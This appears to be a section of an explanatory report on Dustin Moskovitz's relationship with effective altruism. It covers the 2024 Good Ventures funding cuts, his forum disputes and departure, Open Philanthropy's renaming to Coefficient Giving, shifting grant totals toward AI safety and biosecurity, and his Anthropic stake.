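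Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether a grant from Open Philanthropy would have diversified funding, since Tallinn was already willing to fund these projects. Habryka answered that he had wanted the money for running costs, so that donors other than Tallinn could use the system too. He conceded that it was "not a crazy decision" to leave these costs to Tallinn, and said the discouragement had done more harm than the refusal. Much of that discouragement came from casual conversations, which outsiders cannot check.

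Moskovitz did not dispute the story. He was sorry that Open Philanthropy might have put Habryka off, agreed that they had "lost valuable time and energy", and wrote, "I regret that and accept a good deal of responsibility." He also accepted Habryka's report that his decisions were having a chilling effect on Open Philanthropy's staff and promised to try to reduce it.

Habryka also thought Open Philanthropy could have done more to prevent the FTX disaster or limit the damage. He thought the people who had done the most for the community's reputation afterwards, whom he didn't name, were among those now losing funding. He believed that the grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, taken together, were bad for the world, though he expected the vast majority of readers to disagree.

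### Was it about reputation?

Many readers concluded, partly because of Moskovitz's own comments, that he was worried about bad publicity. Early in the thread, Habryka guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong views about work that could harm their reputation or was "weird" in a way that had other downsides. Moskovitz called this basically right and added that the downsides affected the EA brand as well as him and his wife. He wrote that digital minds research could make people think that concerns about AI safety depended on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films.

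He later took back this endorsement, saying readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing to. He said he did see digital minds as deserving moral concern and wanted another funder to support the research, ideally one who would also help explain it to the public. He argued that "PR risk" was too narrow a description because it left out energy, attention, stress and political influence. When people kept using the term, he wrote that speaking up had been a mistake and that he would stop, then took that back too and apologised for getting frustrated. By May 2025 he had deleted his forum account, according to *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (Timothy Telleen-Lawton, 2025).

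Even so, reputation was clearly one of his reasons. One commenter observed that most of the past year's bad press had been about work that Good Ventures was still funding. Moskovitz agreed that bad press would continue, but said he came from the "less is less" school of PR. He also refused to give more detail about particular decisions because critics within EA would use it as "attack surface". He probably expected each unusual grant to bring several kinds of trouble, including bad publicity.

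Another commenter suggested that Good Ventures give a large sum to an independent organisation that would make its own grants, so that Moskovitz could truthfully say he did not control its decisions. He had once proposed this himself, but his team had told him it was naive to think critics would accept it.

His example was Chesa Boudin, a controversial former district attorney of San Francisco. Moskovitz wrote that many people in the city reviled him and Tuna for supporting Boudin. He had not voted for Boudin, and the only link was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported Boudin. A public statement explaining this had helped only a little.

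The example shows how far blame can extend, but it is an imperfect test because Good Ventures had chosen that grantee itself. An endowed organisation would choose its own grantees, and some critics might care about the difference. Habryka agreed that an endowment would not protect Moskovitz's reputation. He still favoured one because it would create a funder whose funding Moskovitz could not later cut off, though he thought it was probably too late. Moskovitz said he might reconsider the idea in some years if attracting other donors proved impossible.

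### Right-of-centre policy and the 2025 reopening

The argument continued after the thread ended. By November 2024, Habryka was claiming that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied, "This is false." Habryka asked for evidence and had an AI model search Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for right-of-centre American think tanks, but it found none. When he asked the same model for left-of-centre grants, it included charities working on housing and plant-based food, so the search is weak evidence for his claim.

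Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, is a better source. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and much narrower than Habryka had claimed, and that his team regularly sent such projects to other donors. He thought good projects were in short supply, not money, since millions of dollars were available for them. Habryka described the political limit too broadly, but he was right that it existed, and Good Ventures had not made it public.

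Habryka also argued in the podcast that Open Philanthropy's staff had become more cautious than Moskovitz needed them to be. He claimed that they had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so they would only propose projects that were obviously low-risk. Telleen-Lawton, who introduced the podcast, warned that the episode was one-sided. Berger had already accepted in the 2024 thread that a "non-trivial" share of his staff's most valuable grants might now be off limits, but he declined to call the share "huge", as Habryka had.

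On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced in the same thread that Good Ventures was again open to funding some of these areas. Good Ventures would now support recommended work on digital minds, and would consider case by case more right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-run future. The announcement did not mention invertebrates, wild animals or rationalist groups. Open Philanthropy did not think the change was "a huge update", because it was already directing more money from other donors.

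It is hard to identify a grant that followed. Other funders had already moved into digital minds by then. In May 2025, *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (zdgroff, 2025) announced research and career fellowships from Longview Philanthropy, working with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. Longview opened a new round in 2026, with applications closing on 24 July. Its *Request for Proposals* invited work on the possible consciousness, moral status and legal position of AI systems. It is unclear whether any of the money came from Good Ventures.

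## What Moskovitz rejected in effective altruism and what he kept

The 2024 cuts were small, so Moskovitz's other statements and grants are a better guide to what he thinks of effective altruism as a whole. He avoids calling himself an effective altruist, has left the movement's main forum and dislikes some of its norms of discussion. But he gives more money to its priorities than he did before FTX collapsed.

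### The name

Moskovitz doesn't seem to have plainly renounced the EA label in public, but he hasn't embraced it since the collapse either. Journalists have been more willing to apply it to him. In 2024 the American news site Puck described him and Tuna as "the patron saints of effective altruism", particularly after Bankman-Fried's fall.

He came closest to explaining himself in October 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*. The interviewer, a critic of EA, suggested that anyone who gave effective altruists millions was "enabling the whole lot of them". Moskovitz replied that "there is no EA org" and compared the charge to accusing someone of giving money to Antifa, a loose network of far-left activists with no central body. He said he gave money to particular organisations for particular work. He complained that outsiders treat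 EA as a monolith when its members constantly disagree. Some want to pause AI development, for example, but he had not signed their letter.

Throughout the interview, Moskovitz talked about effective altruists as a group he was not part of, even when he defended them. He described his first grants as "starting to donate near the EA community".

His answer is accurate but incomplete. No headquarters accepts donations on behalf of EA, but Open Philanthropy for years funded organisations that exist mainly to grow the movement. So Moskovitz's money had supported the movement itself as well as separate projects run by effective altruists.

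The letter that Moskovitz and Tuna published in November 2025 does not use the name "effective altruism", but it keeps much of the movement's vocabulary. They write about "radical empathy" for all people and animals, and about looking for problems that are important, neglected and tractable.

### The community and the forum

In June 2024, Moskovitz told Habryka that he had long assumed he would not live up to Habryka's values. "I'm only trying to get back into integrity with my own," he wrote. He made a broader complaint in early 2025, when Ozzie Gooen, a regular writer on the EA Forum, asked for more clarity about how Open Philanthropy and the movement were related.

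Gooen had the impression that Open Philanthropy paid for most EA activity but did not consider itself very EA. He thought it treated the relationship as a series of transactions, in which it might give a group $20,000 if it expected more than $20,000 of value from the members who went on to useful jobs. Many people in EA saw it as a community whose members looked out for each other, and they assumed that Open Philanthropy's leaders were partly accountable to that community.

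Moskovitz replied that the community shared a question, how to do the most good, but not an answer. He found it "often specifically alien to me and my values". He also thought making the community accountable to Open Philanthropy was just as hard. He could withdraw funding after the fact, which would greatly damage the community's reputation, but he couldn't have stopped Bankman-Fried from going on podcasts. He also couldn't stop the one or two effective altruists who seemed to have joined DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, as it dismantled the foreign aid agency USAID. He added that people on the social network Bluesky were blaming EA for the whole thing.

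The evidence for the DOGE example was weak. When a reader asked who the people involved were, another could cite only one man's forum account and deleted website, and a rumoured tweet by a second man that nobody could find. Gooen answered that most effective altruists would not hold Open Philanthropy responsible for either case. He thought Open Philanthropy should say clearly if avoiding criticism from certain groups affected its decisions.

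Moskovitz told Gooen that he would not discuss it further and did not plan to participate on the forum anymore. The forum now shows the comment as anonymous because he deleted his account, but the exchange leaves little doubt that he wrote it. One reader, who said the two of them didn't agree on very much, asked him to come back because he was "often a voice of reason".

After Moskovitz left, his organisation, Coefficient Giving, continued to post updates on the forum. One update in 2026 offered funding to people who organise local groups.

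### Decoupling

Moskovitz's objection to decoupling was mainly directed at the rationalists. In June 2024 he called them "the force that actively makes room for it", apparently meaning racist or otherwise extreme opinions. Manifest 2024, a conference at Lightcone's Berkeley campus, had just drawn criticism over some attendees' views. He wrote that he could not control which norms the EA community chose, "but I can control whether I fuel it".

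Moskovitz's own history is part of the good case for decoupling. He told Stratechery that when he first met effective altruists who worried about AI, in about 2012, he dismissed their concern as "sci-fi". He thought people would develop AI on isolated machines and turn it off if something went wrong. He now considers that view "so dumb", since companies connected their systems to the internet almost immediately. If effective altruists had listened only to respectable opinions, they might never have brought him the cause that now receives the most money.

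People can judge an argument on its merits without inviting the person who made it to a conference, and a donor doesn't have to pay for the venue. Moskovitz objected mostly to the hosting and paying, and I think he is right about that.

He does want a kind of decoupling for himself, though. When he says he funds particular organisations and not "EA", he is asking people to judge his grants separately from everything else effective altruists say and do. The Bluesky threads illustrate how rarely outsiders agree to that.

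### The change of name to Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its communications director explained in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of its history it had worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, and that many people still thought the two were the same. By then it also ran funds with several donors, including one against lead poisoning that had raised more than $125 million from a dozen partners.

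Open Philanthropy also had smaller reasons to change its name. People often confused it with better-known organisations. The word "open" had partly referred to its unusual transparency. It had once published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but it gave up much of that transparency as it grew. Its leaders discussed a new name in February 2025 but agreed to keep the old one unless they found another they loved.

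EA's reputation was not among the stated reasons for the new name, and neither this account nor Berger's essay for Coefficient Giving (2025), published the same day, mentions effective altruism. The omission doesn't settle much, because an organisation that wanted to escape the association might well keep quiet about it. But "Open Philanthropy" had no obvious reference to EA, so replacing it would have been an odd way to get away from the movement. Tuna also told Stanford PACS that the decision was Berger's, which makes the new name weak evidence of what Moskovitz thinks.

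The reason about other donors is better supported. According to Berger's essay, they gave over $100 million in 2024. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that they gave over $200 million in 2025, out of a total of more than $1 billion. Good Ventures still paid for roughly four-fifths of the work, and Berger expected the partnership with it to grow.

### Where the money went

In early 2023 Moskovitz wrote that he and his colleagues were underfunding existential risks "even without longtermism math", which presumably means even if they ignored the value of future generations. He said this was because the FTX Future Fund had disappeared and he had come to expect powerful AI sooner. He expected spending to rise, and it eventually did.

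Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the recent figures for those two causes. The 2022 figures are rougher. One comes from the forum reader's count of longtermist grants, and the other is what remains of that year's total after subtracting that count.

| Area | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | about $160m, with biosecurity and EA community growth | $168m | $351m | on track for over $1bn |
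| Biosecurity | counted with AI | $30m | $65m | over $150m by about September |
| Global health, farm animals and related work | about $490m | no comparable figure | over $400m | includes a $276m grant for malaria nets |

Spending on AI and biosecurity in 2024 was only a little above the 2022 level, then doubled in a year. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. A recent $160 million grant went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient Giving says it is moving fast partly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and partly because it expects many new donors and wants there to be organisations ready to use their money.

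It has also loosened its own controls, so that a typical grant in this area now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. That is a little surprising, because in 2024 Moskovitz said he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough. He may have come to trust it more, or he may have cared mainly about the kinds of grant he had already ruled out.

Funding for global health and farm animals has done less well. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports "over $400 million" for people and farm animals, which is, if anything, below the 2022 level. The main cause was probably lower support for the charities GiveWell recommends. According to GiveWell, Open Philanthropy gave them $350 million in 2022, but only $300 million over the next three years combined.

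That decline may now be over. GiveWell had not expected the support to continue past 2025, but Coefficient Giving renewed it, partly because it had reassessed how cost-effective GiveWell's recommendations were. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving made its largest grant ever, the $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which it funded with GiveWell. The recipient, the Against Malaria Foundation, also announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that it would benefit if those investments did well.

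The share for farm animals is unclear because the 2025 figure combines it with the share for people. Coefficient Giving says it is significantly increasing its farm animal work in 2026, and it invited proposals that year for more humane ways to slaughter fish.

Moskovitz kept EA's main priorities, but the balance between them changed. His January 2023 remark that most of the funding went to global health is probably out of date. These totals may understate the change in his own giving because they include money from other donors, who gave mostly to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

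Tuna's views moved in the same direction. She told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy she had cared most about global health and had not fully felt her colleagues' urgency about AI. She changed her mind as she watched AI advance, though she said she felt no less urgency about global health.

Organisations that promote EA or its methods have also continued to receive support. In 2026 Coefficient Giving planned to nearly triple the money available from its Effective Giving & Careers fund, which supports groups that help people donate or choose jobs more effectively. The groups it already backed directed about $300 million in 2025.

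### The Anthropic stake

Moskovitz stepped down as Asana's chief executive in 2025, partly to spend more time on AI. He told Stratechery that October that he thought AI was really dangerous and expected "something pretty bad" to happen. He also said companies would get further in the long run if they went more slowly. He was an observer on the board of Anthropic, the AI company behind Claude, and had been one of its earliest investors. He said that even safety research could help a company build more dangerous systems, and that he did not feel he had resolved that tension.

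Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The New York Times profiled Moskovitz that day in an article that Jacobine (2026) shared on LessWrong as *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The newspaper called him "deeply involved in the effective altruism movement" and the biggest funder of AI safety non-profits. It also reported that he and Tuna had moved their Anthropic stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman would not name the non-profit.

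Moskovitz told the newspaper, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing." He said that Anthropic and every other leading developer "should slow down and stop racing". This is stronger than what he said in the Stratechery interview, but it doesn't contradict his refusal to sign the pause letter, since a company can slow down without pausing.

He had given a similar reason for backing OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave the company an early $30 million grant, and in a forum comment, probably from 2023, Moskovitz wrote, "My hope is we actually slowed acceleration by participating". He was certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. The Times says he later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business. He has now twice supported an AI developer in the hope of making the field safer, and both times he ended up unhappy with how fast it was moving.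 He may still have made both companies safer than they would have been, but that is very hard to check.

Giving up the profit is good evidence that Moskovitz means what he says about money. It doesn't remove every conflict of interest, because the causes the non-profit supports will still gain if Anthropic's shares rise.

### Outside judgements of his distance from EA

Critics on the left tend to think the movement's good intentions are a cover. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that effective altruists talk about helping distant strangers, but if you trace their funding, "the circle increasingly ends at other effective altruists". Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, objects that the technology industry took ideas about cost-effectiveness from development economists and now uses them to excuse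 reckless ways of getting rich. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, writes that some of Anthropic's newly rich employees are effective altruists "hiding in plain sight".

On this view, Moskovitz's distance from EA is cosmetic, since he dropped the name and kept giving. That is partly right, because avoiding the label has changed very little about where his money goes, and much of it goes to AI safety groups and career programmes with close ties to the movement. But his largest grant is paying for malaria nets in the Congo, which is as clear a case of helping distant strangers as any. Grants for AI safety are harder to defend against Jacobin's charge, because the most visible beneficiaries so far are the researchers, although everyone will benefit if the research works.

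Moskovitz's break with the rationalists was substantial, and Lightcone nearly ran out of money after it. He has argued about effective altruism in public, under his own name, for years.

Some effective altruists worry instead that people who call themselves "EA-adjacent" are overreacting to FTX and making the movement look worse. The usual example is Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is married to Holden Karnofsky. The forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* quotes her as saying of effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology", and calling it "a bit of an outdated term". One commenter in a thread by Gooen argued that such answers make the speaker look shifty and EA look toxic. The commenter thought it would be better to admit to some overlap and say that EA does not guide the company.

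Gooen was more relaxed about it. He thought it was probably safer for both sides if AI companies kept their distance from EA, because Bankman-Fried's constant talk about EA had hurt the movement when FTX collapsed. He had also heard of people losing out on AI policy jobs because of their history in EA. If that is right, people may avoid the label for ordinary career reasons that have little to do with FTX.

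FTX explains part of Moskovitz's behaviour. More than two years after the collapse, he was still bringing up Bankman-Fried's podcasts as an example of what he could not control. But he also objected to particular norms and grants for reasons unrelated to FTX, and he has been much more open about his connection to the movement than Amodei was.

Moskovitz's departure from the forum also did little apparent financial harm. Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by more than half that year, though some readers had worried that EA projects would get less money. The more serious harm may be the "vacuum of leadership" that Gooen described. He thought that Open Philanthropy had great power over EA because it paid for so much of it, but tried not to take much responsibility for the organisations it funded. Moskovitz's departure made that problem a little worse, because members could no longer argue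 with the main donor in public.
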